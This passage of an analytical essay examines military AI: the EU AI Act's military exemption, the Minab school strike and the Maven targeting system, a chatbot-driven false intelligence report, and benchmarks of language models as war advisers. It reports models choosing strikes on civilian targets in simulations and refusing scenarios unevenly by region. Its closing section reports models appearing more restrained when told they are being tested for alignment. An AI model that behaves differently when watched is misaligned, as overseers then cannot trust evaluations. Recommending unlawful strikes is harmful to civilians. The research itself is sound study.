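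The courts' evidence is also incomplete, because researchers cannot observe whether most prisoners would have committed new crimes if judges had released them. In targeting, this evidence is almost entirely missing, because a dead man cannot show by his later conduct that he was a civilian. If the army counts him as a fighter by default, as American officials reportedly did with men killed by drones, developers may use that record as a correct example when they train the next version of the system. The army also cannot calculate the positive predictive value (PPV) in Chouldechova's formula without establishing who the dead were.

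Deeks concludes that military errors do more harm to the people affected than court errors do, but have less serious consequences for the institution responsible. She therefore wants more domestic oversight of military algorithms than military decisions normally receive.

### An enemy who adapts, and a law based on status

A defendant may lie on a questionnaire but can do little about his criminal record, whereas an armed group can study how an army finds its members and change their habits. If its fighters learn that the army looks for people who change phones often, they can stop doing so, and the software will then flag mostly civilians who change phones for innocent reasons. Accuracy may therefore fall after the first successful attacks, and a test done before the war would not detect the drop.

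Armies have a better reason for secrecy than Northpointe, which stood to lose only a commercial advantage by publishing its formula, because an enemy who knows which traits an army looks for can learn how to avoid detection. Deeks warns, however, of a "double black box", in which an algorithm that nobody can explain operates inside a military organisation that outsiders cannot see into. She proposes that armies publish the legal basis for using algorithms, along with the purposes, costs and safeguards, while keeping specific data and predictions secret.

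Soldiers also follow different legal rules from criminal courts. A criminal court should punish people for what they have done and treat like cases alike. Under the law of war, soldiers may attack an enemy fighter while he sleeps but must spare a civilian who merely supports the enemy's cause. Military software should therefore treat fighters and civilians differently, so the question of fairness arises mainly among civilians.

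For civilians, the natural measure is the false-positive rate, which is their chance of being listed by mistake. The rule of distinction concerns whether a particular target is lawful, which is closer to the judge's question. An army could satisfy that rule equally well in both imaginary districts and still expose one district's civilians to five times the risk. Only a rule on equal treatment would address the difference, such as the ban on adverse distinction, if that ban covers targeting.

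### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, imposes its main duties on "high-risk" civilian systems. These include software that police use to assess whether someone will reoffend, and remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database.

Article 10, as published by the European Commission, requires developers to use data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The data must also suit the place where people will use the system and how people behave there. Developers must examine the data for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, and take steps to prevent and reduce it. They must also address their assumptions about what the data measures. A similar rule would force the developers in the phone-card example to address theirs.

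To find bias, developers may need sensitive information such as people's ethnicity or health. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, allows more developers and users to process such data for this purpose, but only in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. SIPRI's experts faced the same dilemma over surveillance in a military setting, where the people being watched can seldom enforce safeguards against a foreign army.

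Article 13, on transparency, requires developers to make a high-risk system clear enough for users to interpret its output. They must also supply instructions that cover its accuracy and known risks. According to Nathalie Smuha's introductory note to the law, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, developers must register high-risk systems in an EU database. Public authorities must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it.

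Human oversight comes under *Article 14*, also in the European Commission's text. Developers must supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or reverse the output, or stop the system.

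For remote biometric identification, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate verification matters because if each reviewer independently catches half of the false matches, only a quarter get past both, but if the second reviewer merely trusts the first, half still get through. The Patriot crews of 2003 showed how people in three places can accept the same error. The article allows an exception for police, border control, migration and asylum where a second check is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match in these fields can be among the most harmful.

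*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that regulators still lack clear standards for judging whether oversight is "effective" or whether an overseer recognises automation bias. The Act also does not specify which differences between groups are unacceptable, so it does not settle the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe.

### The duties in force in December 2026

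Most of these duties do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for the high-risk uses described above start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products on 2 August 2028. The July amendment delayed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. Systems in use before the start date come under the rules only if someone significantly changes their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

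One of the bans in force since February 2025 forbids predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Some transparency rules began to apply in August 2026, but they mainly require telling people when they are dealing with a chatbot or synthetic content, which would not help a defendant understand a risk score. The July amendment also softened a training duty, so organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure a sufficient level of it.

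In 2024, Blanchard and Bruun contrasted the military talks with civilian efforts on bias that were well under way, citing the AI Act as an example. The contrast is fair for the law as written, but the Act's duty to help reviewers stay aware of automation bias does not yet bind developers of police software, and it does not bind developers of targeting software either.

### The military exemption

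Even after the high-risk rules begin, the Act will not cover AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by public bodies or private companies. Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives two reasons. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force.

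The treaty argument is strong, since governments would probably not have accepted EU supervision of their weapons. The argument from international law is weaker because humanitarian law treaties, though they bind armies, contain nothing as specific as the AI Act's Article 10 on data or Article 14 on automation bias. Lawyers have to derive those duties from general rules such as constant care, and states still disagree about how far those rules go.

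The exemption depends on what people use a system for, so the same software can fall inside or outside the Act:

- If police take over a military surveillance system, the Act applies, and the police must make sure that the system complies.
- If a company sells one product to both armies and police, the product must comply, although the army's own use remains exempt.
- If an army adopts a civilian product, with or without changes, its use is exempt.

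An army that buys a face-recognition system built for the police may therefore benefit from carefully chosen data and a well-designed display. But the Act would not forbid the army from using the system in a country whose people the data does not represent, or from acting on a match that only one hurried officer has approved.

An article on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law forum, argues that national security, which the Act exempts, is also hard to separate from public security, which it covers. For example, a watch list of terrorism suspects may serve both an intelligence agency and the border police. The article adds that a future court ruling could narrow the exemption to match earlier European case law.

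### Should the military standard be stricter?

A person on a target list cannot appeal, and killing them cannot be undone. Both facts support stricter rules for armies than for courts, because all the protection has to come before the attack, through better data, testing and review. It is odd that the Act will require a European company to examine its data for bias before selling software that scores job applicants, another high-risk use, but not before selling software that helps select people for attack.

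People who think civilian rules are unsuitable for combat can point to speed, secrecy and the danger of inaction. A Patriot crew with a minute to stop a missile cannot wait for two separate reviews. An army cannot collect representative data on an enemy who hides, or enter its target-finding software in a public register. Missing a real threat can also kill soldiers and the civilians they protect, so a rule that reduces false alarms without regard to missed threats would be dangerous.

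The objection about speed hardly applies to target lists that staff compile over days or weeks. The Act is also more flexible than such critics assume. Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context of use, and Article 10 requires error-free data only "to the best extent possible". A second half-hour review of each person on Lavender's list would have added about six days in total, a feasible delay when deciding whether to kill someone.

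Secrecy is harder to overcome. ProPublica needed individual scores and outcomes, not just Northpointe's policies, to find the unequal error rates in COMPAS, and an army will not publish such data in wartime. If it published its laws and policies, as Deeks proposes, citizens would learn only what it is supposed to do. Inspectors with security clearance could run ProPublica's comparison in secret if the army had recorded why it listed each person and had tried to find out afterwards who that person was.

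## Minab and the Chinese ship: two intelligence errors in the 2026 Iran war

Military secrecy also makes it hard to judge the Maven Smart System, the targeting software that American forces relied on in their 2026 war with Iran, but two intelligence errors from that war have become public. On 28 February, the first day of the war, an American missile hit a girls' primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. That spring, an analyst who had used an AI chatbot wrongly reported that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons, and American forces prepared to board it.

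### Maven's place in the targeting process

Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the system, started with computer vision, software that recognises objects in images. In an interview with the Carnegie Endowment, the journalist Katrina Manson traces that choice to the project's first chief, Colonel Drew Cukor, who wanted a project that could demonstrate the future of war.

The present system, which the data company Palantir built, does much more. An NPR interview reproduced in Stealth Edit Watch's *NPR Removes Mention of Bloomberg Journalist's Role* describes more than 160 intelligence feeds. Computer vision helps identify possible targets and locate American forces. Anthropic's Claude, a large language model (a program that learns from vast amounts of text and generates more), speeds up the steps before a target is approved, but not the approval itself. It can also help plan courses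 of action and match weapons to targets.

Maven is a decision-support system. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used it to identify the most important targets in Iran and to help choose weapons. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

That is one target every 86 seconds, but the rate alone does not show how carefully people checked each one. A hundred analysts working ten hours each could have spent an hour on every target, though that time would have been wasted if they had looked only at old records.

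### The school beside the naval base

The school stood less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite images from 2013 show the two sharing a compound, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). An Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times also dates the dividing wall to between 2013 and 2016. In *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, which summarizes CNN's reporting for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Yuan (2026) writes that images from December 2025 appear to show people playing in the school yard. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* showed that the school also had a website and had been active online for years.

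The missile probably hit where it was aimed. Reuters found signs of at least seven explosions along a line about 325 metres long that included the school, which suggests that planners had listed several buildings as parts of one base. The Washington Post (2026) reported that an error on the target list was probably the cause. According to a New York Times report summarised by Human Rights Watch (2026), officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, created the coordinates from outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

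Apparently, someone in the intelligence services had noticed the change, but the information did not reach the people choosing targets. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, an analyst recorded changes at the site years before the strike, but others missed the note and the relevant computer systems did not exchange information. One of CNN's sources said a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes, but its findings never reached the target database. These may be two descriptions of the same event.

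### The database warnings

CNN reported a more serious allegation in July. Three sources said that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Yuan writes that two databases, the Modernized Integrated Database and the newer Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System, marked the Iranian entries as needing an update before use. Two of the sources said that commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency", a claim CNN repeated in a later article by Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

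Pentagon leaders were pressing for more targets in the last days before the war and for weeks afterwards, the sources said. Analysts therefore updated the most threatening targets first, such as missile launchers and aircraft. When the war began, many low-priority entries, including the school's, had not been updated, and some were a decade old.

Updating the launchers' records first made sense because launchers move. Attacking sites whose records nobody had updated is much harder to defend. The United States and Israel chose the day the war began, and buildings do not move, so planners could have left a low-priority building off the first day's list until someone had looked at a recent image. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, by contrast, had about a minute to decide. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, a duty Human Rights Watch cites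 in its analysis of Minab. It is difficult to argue that verification was infeasible if the record itself included an instruction to check.

Outdated intelligence is well supported as a cause, but the claim that warnings were bypassed rests on anonymous sources who spoke to one news organisation, CNN. The New Arab, Xinhua and Common Dreams repeated CNN's report without confirming it independently. It is also unclear whether the people working in Maven saw the same warnings as the commanders.

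### Whether Maven proposed the school

On 12 March more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In that article David Petraeus, a retired American general, says AI helped with the targeting but he believes a human made the final decision. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign had already blamed humans instead of AI, Albergotti reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

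All these accounts could be true, because "recommended" might describe several different events:

- Maven copied an old database entry onto a list of targets.
- Maven ranked the entry high enough for an attack on the first day.
- Computer vision examined images of the building and classified it as military.

If Maven only copied the entry, a person using a spreadsheet could have produced the same result. If it ranked the school highly, it may have brought forward an attack that analysts would otherwise have had time to prevent. If it misclassified the school from images, that would be a failure of machine recognition, as with the grain store in SIPRI's test case, but the public evidence points to an old record instead.

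AI could also have contributed without making any mistake. If staff could have processed only 100 targets on the first day, they would probably have chosen launchers and aircraft, for which they had newer information, and might have left the building in Minab for later. Ben Daniel makes a similar argument about Gaza. For Minab this is a guess, because American planners drew up long target lists for earlier air wars without such software.

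### Official statements and the UN mission

President Trump told reporters on 7 March that the strike was "done by Iran", ProPublica reported. Two days later he suggested that Iran might have Tomahawk missiles. He offered no evidence for either claim. According to an Associated Press report carried by KTNV, he then said he was not sure who was to blame, and later that he would accept the result of the Pentagon's investigation. In July he told Fox News "it is possible" that old intelligence or an American mistake was the cause, but he also suggested that images of American missile fragments might be "AI generated".

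Experts consulted for CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* found the fragments consistent with a Tomahawk, but CNN could not confirm that they came from the school. A video authenticated by the research group Bellingcat is better evidence because it shows a Tomahawk striking next to the school. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that the military's own preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible. The Washington Post and the Associated Press obtained similar accounts, each from an American official and one other person. The two outlets may have spoken to the same two people, but together with the video, these reports make American responsibility very likely.

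A UN mission also attributed the strike to the United States and found grounds to believe that it was a war crime. "Grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a court would apply. At a trial, the alleged warnings could be important evidence, because a commander who attacks after being told that a record is unreliable may have been reckless rather than merely careless. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for this crime.

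Of the death toll estimates below, the lowest comes from the UN mission and the highest from Iranian state media. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gave an early figure as the United States opened its formal investigation.

| Reported deaths | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|
| 157 | UN mission, according to EconoTimes |
| At least 165 | Michigan Public |
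| More than 170 | Klare |
| At least 175 | Iranian authorities, according to Human Rights Watch |
| 182 (168 children and 14 adults) | Iranian state media, according to Cohen |

Human Rights Watch reviewed lists with dozens of names and matched some of them to names and ages on body bags and caskets. These matches support part of the Iranian count but cannot establish the total.

### The unpublished inquiry

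The American military normally assesses the damage from a strike in three stages. According to Cohen's sources, analysts completed the first two within a week and found that the United States had hit the school. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, examine all the relevant images and other intelligence. Commanders had not ordered that stage by early July, which the sources called unprecedented for a noteworthy strike.

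An American official told CNN that a separate inquiry was meant to replace this review, because the case needed investigators from outside CENTCOM and the agencies involved in the strike. The concern has some merit, since the DIA would have been examining the consequences of its own outdated data. But the review would not have assigned blame, and one source, who thought the Pentagon was in "damage control", said it could have run alongside the inquiry. A year earlier, a DIA assessment had contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job.

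A general from outside CENTCOM led the inquiry and submitted an initial report to CENTCOM in April, so the command under investigation controlled what happened to the findings. The official attributed the delay to a need for further work, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. Meanwhile, CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, although other commanders were still launching strikes and could have used the information to avoid the same error.

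*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported in July that members of Congress wanted the inquiry's findings published. The Pentagon had still not published them on 23 October, when Petraeus gave his opinion about AI's part.

### Fewer staff and more AI

Before the war, the Pentagon had cut its main centre for preventing civilian casualties from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, according to a report cited by The Intercept (2026). The centre also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and began developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments.

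Nobody can say whether the missing staff would have saved the school. Current and former members of the wider civilian-harm programme told ProPublica that it was impossible to know whether a stronger team could have prevented casualties in Yemen and Iran, but they thought it could have made a difference, partly by starting inquiries into deaths immediately. An AI assistant might help nine people get through more cases, but scrapping the database is a strange choice, because the old records would be useful for testing the assistant's assessments.

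The Decoder reports that the military also expects AI to close the gaps in its targeting records. Software could do part of this work well by comparing thousands of old entries with new satellite images and flagging any site where a fence or playground has appeared, a job that would bore and exhaust human analysts.

At Minab, however, better detection might have changed little. If CNN's sources are right, a surveillance tool had already detected the changes, and commanders had been warned that the entries were old. If a new program only added more warnings, commanders could bypass those too. A more direct remedy would be to keep any outdated entry off the strike list until a named analyst had examined a recent image. At half an hour per site, 50 analysts could check 1,000 sites in one ten-hour day. The delay could matter for mobile launchers, but seldom for a low-priority fixed building.

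### The Chinese ship

The second error involved a new document instead of an old one. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the American military during the war. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship and came close to boarding it, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026).

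CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and other outlets mainly repeated its account. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) adds that the analyst worked for Special Operations Command Pacific and had asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's cargo manifest. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* quotes a description of the report as "entirely false" and the phrase "almost started a war". That phrase is a judgment about something that did not happen, but a forced boarding would plainly have risked a clash with China.

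A chatbot could cause such an error. Suppose a manifest lists pumps, valves and strong metal tubes. All have ordinary industrial uses, but some types can also be used in a nuclear programme. If an analyst asks what a weapons programme might do with them, a chatbot can give a fluent and plausible answer even if there is no evidence that the goods are for weapons.

Research on chatbots suggests that users may not check such answers. Defense One (2026) describes a Wharton business school study in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results, and relied on the model's judgment even when they knew it was wrong. A Princeton study found that a popular chatbot's normal answers made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth, much as if they had seen only evidence that confirmed their views. Neither finding shows what this analyst did.

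The format of an intelligence report may have made the error more persuasive. Officers who receive a report under an analyst's name can reasonably assume that the analyst checked the claim. If ten of them pass the claim on, they add no new evidence. To check it independently, someone would have had to go back to the manifest or find another source on the cargo.

### Old data and the meaning of bias

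Neither case fits the usual meaning of "algorithmic bias" in defence policy. Most of the dead in Minab were children at a girls' school, who died because the military still listed the school as part of a base. Nothing published so far suggests that a system selected them because of their sex, ethnicity or religion.

Danks and London use "bias" in a broader, neutral sense, but even in that sense bias has to be systematic, so a single wrong entry is better described as an error. The way analysts chose which entries to update, however, could produce a systematic skew. They started with the most threatening targets, so the oldest information was about the least threatening ones, which may well include the buildings most likely to have passed into civilian use.

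Suppose a target list has 400 high-priority entries, of which 1 percent are wrong, and 600 low-priority entries, of which 5 percent are wrong because nobody has updated them. Of the 34 errors, 30 are in the low-priority part, but the overall error rate of 3.4 percent doesn't show this. The people at risk are those who live, work or study in former military buildings, and they are not a social group in the usual sense.

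The Minab error is closest to what Friedman and Nissenbaum call "emergent" bias, which arises in use, but the usual remedies for bias would not have saved the school. Perfectly balancing the training data and testing Maven on every ethnic group in Iran would not have updated the ten-year-old entry for Minab.

A scholar who looks for prejudice in human decisions might argue that commanders would never have accepted such old records for a city in an allied country. That could be true, and it would bring the case closer to unfair treatment. To support the claim, investigators would need to compare how the military maintains its records in different countries. Until they do, "bad data" or "failure to verify" describes Minab better than "bias".

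Researchers cannot tell from one wrong answer about the Chinese ship whether the chatbot was biased or made an ordinary mistake. They could test for bias by giving it the same manifest many times, changing only the ship's nationality, and counting how often it suggests a weapons programme. If it did so more often for Chinese ships than for Norwegian ones, that would be bias in the neutral sense, and arguably unfair bias.

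### Sparrow's responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow asked who would be to blame if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. He considered three candidates. The programmers may have warned users of the weapon's limits, and they cannot foresee everything a learning system will do. The commander who sends the weapon into battle does not control which targets it chooses. The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that nobody could fairly be blamed, a problem philosophers call the responsibility gap. He argued that using such weapons would therefore be wrong, because a just war requires someone to answer for wrongful deaths.

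His argument does not easily apply to Minab. Maven does not attack by itself, and according to the available accounts, senior commanders approved the strikes. If CNN's sources are right, the commanders had a plain warning that the information was old, so they did not need to predict the behaviour of a machine they did not understand.

A better argument for a responsibility gap is that many people each contributed a little to the attack. An analyst's note went unread, the DIA supplied old data, CENTCOM officers turned the data into coordinates, and commanders approved a long list under pressure. Perhaps none of them knew that the building was a school. But ignorance excuses people only if they took reasonable care to find out. A commander who approves an attack despite a warning to check first can be at fault without knowing what a check would have revealed.

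### Elish's moral crumple zone

Unlike Sparrow, who feared that nobody could be blamed, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried that the wrong person would be blamed. Her paper *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for an accident, even when they had little control over what went wrong, and this protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Public accounts stressed the pilots' mistakes, but the automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

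The analyst in the ship case could easily become a moral crumple zone. The Straits Times writes that an analyst "mistakenly identified" the cargo, while Raw Story blames "a chatbot's bad guess". The analyst probably deserves some blame, since checking a source before writing an intelligence report is the core of the job. But someone also decided to give analysts a chatbot, and others passed the report on and planned an operation without catching the error.

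The people closest to the error in Minab were the officers who prepared the coordinates and the analysts who had not updated the entry. It would be unfair to blame only them if their superiors had demanded targets faster than anyone could check them. Blaming AI could also be unfair, because it would protect the commanders. Albergotti's sources were right to resist blaming AI, but "humans" is too broad an answer when some people set the pace and others had to keep up.

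### What commanders can answer for

Many military lawyers and ethicists reply to Sparrow that commanders remain responsible for how they set up the process, even when they cannot predict each result. A commander decides how many people check a list, how old a record may be and whether anyone may override a warning. Sparrow anticipated part of this reply. He argued that an army can declare the commander responsible for whatever a weapon does, but that this is unfair if the commander had no control over the weapon's choices.

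His objection is strong for a system that learns and attacks alone, but weak for Minab, where the decisions at issue were ordinary ones about time, staff and old records. Commanders could understand them without knowing how a neural network works. The Pentagon's civilian leaders may share the blame, since they reportedly pressed for more targets and had overseen the cuts to the civilian-protection centre.

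The ship case is a little harder for this reply, because a commander may not know how often a chatbot misreads a manifest, but the commander can still require a second source before sending troops to board a foreign ship. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. On that view, an investigation should ask who decided how much checking would come before approval, as well as who pressed the button or signed the list.

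A commander might deserve dismissal for a careless process without being guilty of a crime. Being answerable at least means giving an account of what happened. CENTCOM has had such an account for Minab since April.

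## Language models as military advisers: tests for unlawful advice and regional bias

The analyst in the Chinese ship case used a chatbot to interpret a document. Armed forces also want language models to suggest what to do next. A staff officer describes the situation and the forces available, and the model writes several alternative plans, which the military calls "courses of action", with reasons for each. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon programme that aims to draft whole operations plans with such models.

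AI advisers appeal to militaries because they are fast. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, AI tools in one experiment produced courses of action in under a minute, compared with about 19 minutes for human staff. Of the best tool's plans, 97 percent were viable, compared with 48 percent of the staff's. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that in an earlier trial the AI was about 400 times faster than the staff, but some of its plans would not have worked. A plan can also be viable but unlawful, for example if an aircraft has enough fuel and a safe route to attack a hospital.

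### Advice without an answer key

A language model's military advice is harder to check than an image classifier's labels. A tester can tell when a classifier has labeled a truck as a tank, but has no similar reference answer for whether a government should blockade a port. A language model may recommend force more readily to one country than to another, or suggest a strike and a blockade but leave out talks. Unlike a classifier, it can also give fluent reasons for a poor choice.

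A claim of bias needs a stated standard, as Danks and London pointed out. For people, researchers usually use equal treatment as the standard. For countries, Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, prefer to compare a model's picture of each country with how that country actually behaves, because governments behave differently. By that standard, it is not bias for a model to expect fewer nuclear threats from a country that has promised never to use nuclear weapons first.

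### A simulated air war

Drinkall tested three general-purpose models from companies with Pentagon contracts: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, one model plays all six invented countries. The simulation begins when one of them, Oceana, launches a surprise attack on its neighbour Eastland. The other four include a powerful friend of Eastland and a would-be mediator.

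The war lasts 14 simulated days. Each day every country can send messages and choose up to three other actions from a fixed list, and the model then receives a summary of the consequences. Fifteen of the 30 actions are non-violent, such as peace talks or sanctions. The other 15 are strikes: five on military targets, five on civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five on "dual-use" targets, such as a bridge or a power station.

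The law of war has no separate category for dual-use objects such as bridges. A bridge is a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. The dual-use count therefore shows how often a model selected attacks that need careful legal judgment, while every strike on a purely civilian target appears to violate the rule of distinction.

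Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model:

| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Simulations with any civilian strike | 67% | about 33% | 17% |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike, days 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| The same, days 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

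The first row is each model's total number of civilian strikes divided by its 30 simulations. The totals were 104 for LLaMA-3.1, 45 for GPT-4o and 27 for Gemini-2.5. LLaMA-3.1 attacked civilians in 20 simulations, GPT-4o in about 10 and Gemini-2.5 in 5, and the averages across only those simulations are 5.2, 4.5 and 5.4. The models thus differed in how many simulations included a civilian strike, but hardly in how many civilian targets they attacked in those simulations.

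A typical Gemini-2.5 simulation had no civilian strikes, and the model's average of 0.90 per simulation comes from a few runs with several. An army that tested the model in five simulations would have a 40 percent chance of seeing no civilian strikes. The difference between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 is statistically significant, but GPT-4o's average is not clearly different from either.

Drinkall has no human results for comparison, but random choice provides a baseline. Six countries with three actions a day could take 252 actions in a simulation, not counting messages, and choosing at random would produce about 43 civilian strikes. All three models chose far fewer. Even so, if LLaMA-3.1 took all 252 actions, about one in 70 was an attack on a civilian target, a rate few armies would tolerate in a human planner's suggestions.

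### Counting expected deaths

The measure of civilian harm comes from American practice. Commanders estimate how many civilians a strike will kill and need higher-level approval if the estimate exceeds a set number, which was 30 in Iraq in 2003, according to a legal study that Drinkall cites. Drinkall assigned each civilian or dual-use target a fixed death toll, the average of three of the deadliest comparable attacks in a conflict database.

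The measure counts a strike on a bridge as 5 deaths and one on a hospital as 210, so nine bridges and one hospital average 25.5 deaths per strike. The hospital figure is the average of three attacks that killed 60, 100 and 471 people. Using the median instead would lower the score for the same ten strikes to 14.5. The measure can rank models but not forecast casualties. The study's main table also lists an airport where its action list has a school.

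The measure assigns no number to military targets, so a strike on an airbase inside a city counts as harmless to civilians, and breaches of proportionality in attacks on military targets are missed.

Expected deaths per strike rose during the simulated war for every model. The chance of a civilian strike on a given day also rose, from 2.5 percent in the first four days to 25.3 percent in the last five. A test with only one question per model, at the start, would have missed most of these increases.

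### Whether the region mattered

To test for regional bias, Drinkall varied one sentence to set the war in the South China Sea, the Middle East or Eastern Europe, and ran each model through ten simulated wars in each region. The region did not significantly affect civilian strikes.

Region made some difference to how many dual-use strikes the models chose. Compared with the South China Sea, Gemini-2.5 chose 82 percent more in the Middle East and 56 percent more in Eastern Europe, while LLaMA-3.1 chose 48 percent more in Eastern Europe. This may reflect bias or geography, since a war at sea offers fewer useful targets such as bridges and railway stations.

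Ten simulations can reveal only large differences, so the result for civilian strikes is weak evidence that the models were even-handed. The countries were also fictional, so the test could not show whether a model would accept more deaths among Iranians than among Poles. Drinkall suggests using real countries next.

### Advice to real countries

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) had already used real countries in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*. They wrote 400 diplomatic and military scenarios with blanks for the country names, filled them in with different states and asked seven models the resulting 66,473 questions. When the only options were force and no force, three of the models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, while no model did so for China, India or Russia.

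This could be a bias towards the West, if the models treat Western force as more legitimate, or against it, if they treat Western governments as more warlike. Either way, an American officer who consulted one of those three models would get more encouragement to attack than a Chinese officer with the same problem.

A newer test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026), put the United States at the other end of the ranking. It asked eight models to advise nuclear-armed states in a crisis. The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use to North Korea 31 percent of the time and to the United States 10 percent of the time, the lowest rate of the nine states. France ranked with Russia, and China just below Britain, so the ranking did not divide Western states from the rest. The two benchmarks used different models, and one measured force of any kind while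 the other measured nuclear options. Their results therefore do not contradict each other, but the second could not have been predicted from the first.

Jensen and colleagues warn that such differences are not automatically bias, because some states do threaten early nuclear use. Choi and colleagues therefore compared models' votes with real ones. They asked four models to vote as each permanent member of the UN Security Council on 66 resolutions that had failed. When voting as Western members, the models were more supportive of the resolutions than those members had been.

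Another of their tests is less convincing. The models had to guess who had vetoed a resolution that had in fact passed, and they mostly named Russia. A well-informed diplomat might do the same, since Russia has cast more vetoes than any other member.

### Newer models and the law of war

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the countries' names removed. They measured how often a model's plan respected the legal limits in the scenario:

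| Model | Lawful recommendations |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 75.6% |
| Three small models for use on a laptop | 31.0–38.5% |

Three of the tested models, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, also graded the answers. They used checklists written by military lawyers, which limits the scope for favouritism, but independent graders would have been better.

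The models' refusals varied by region. The three commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet Union, even though the violence was similar. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to company policies on sensitive topics. A headquarters that relied on such a model would get advice in one region but not in another, for reasons unrelated to the law.

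### What a simulation can show

Small changes in wording can alter the results substantially. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 recent models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Half the prompts began with a sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values. That sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3. It also changed which factor influenced the answers most, from the chance of success in 17 of the 20 models to civilian casualties in 12.

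After the extra sentence was added, the models mostly gave less weight to success and public support. They did not clearly give more weight to civilian deaths. A model may therefore appear restrained in an obvious safety test but apply other priorities in actual use.

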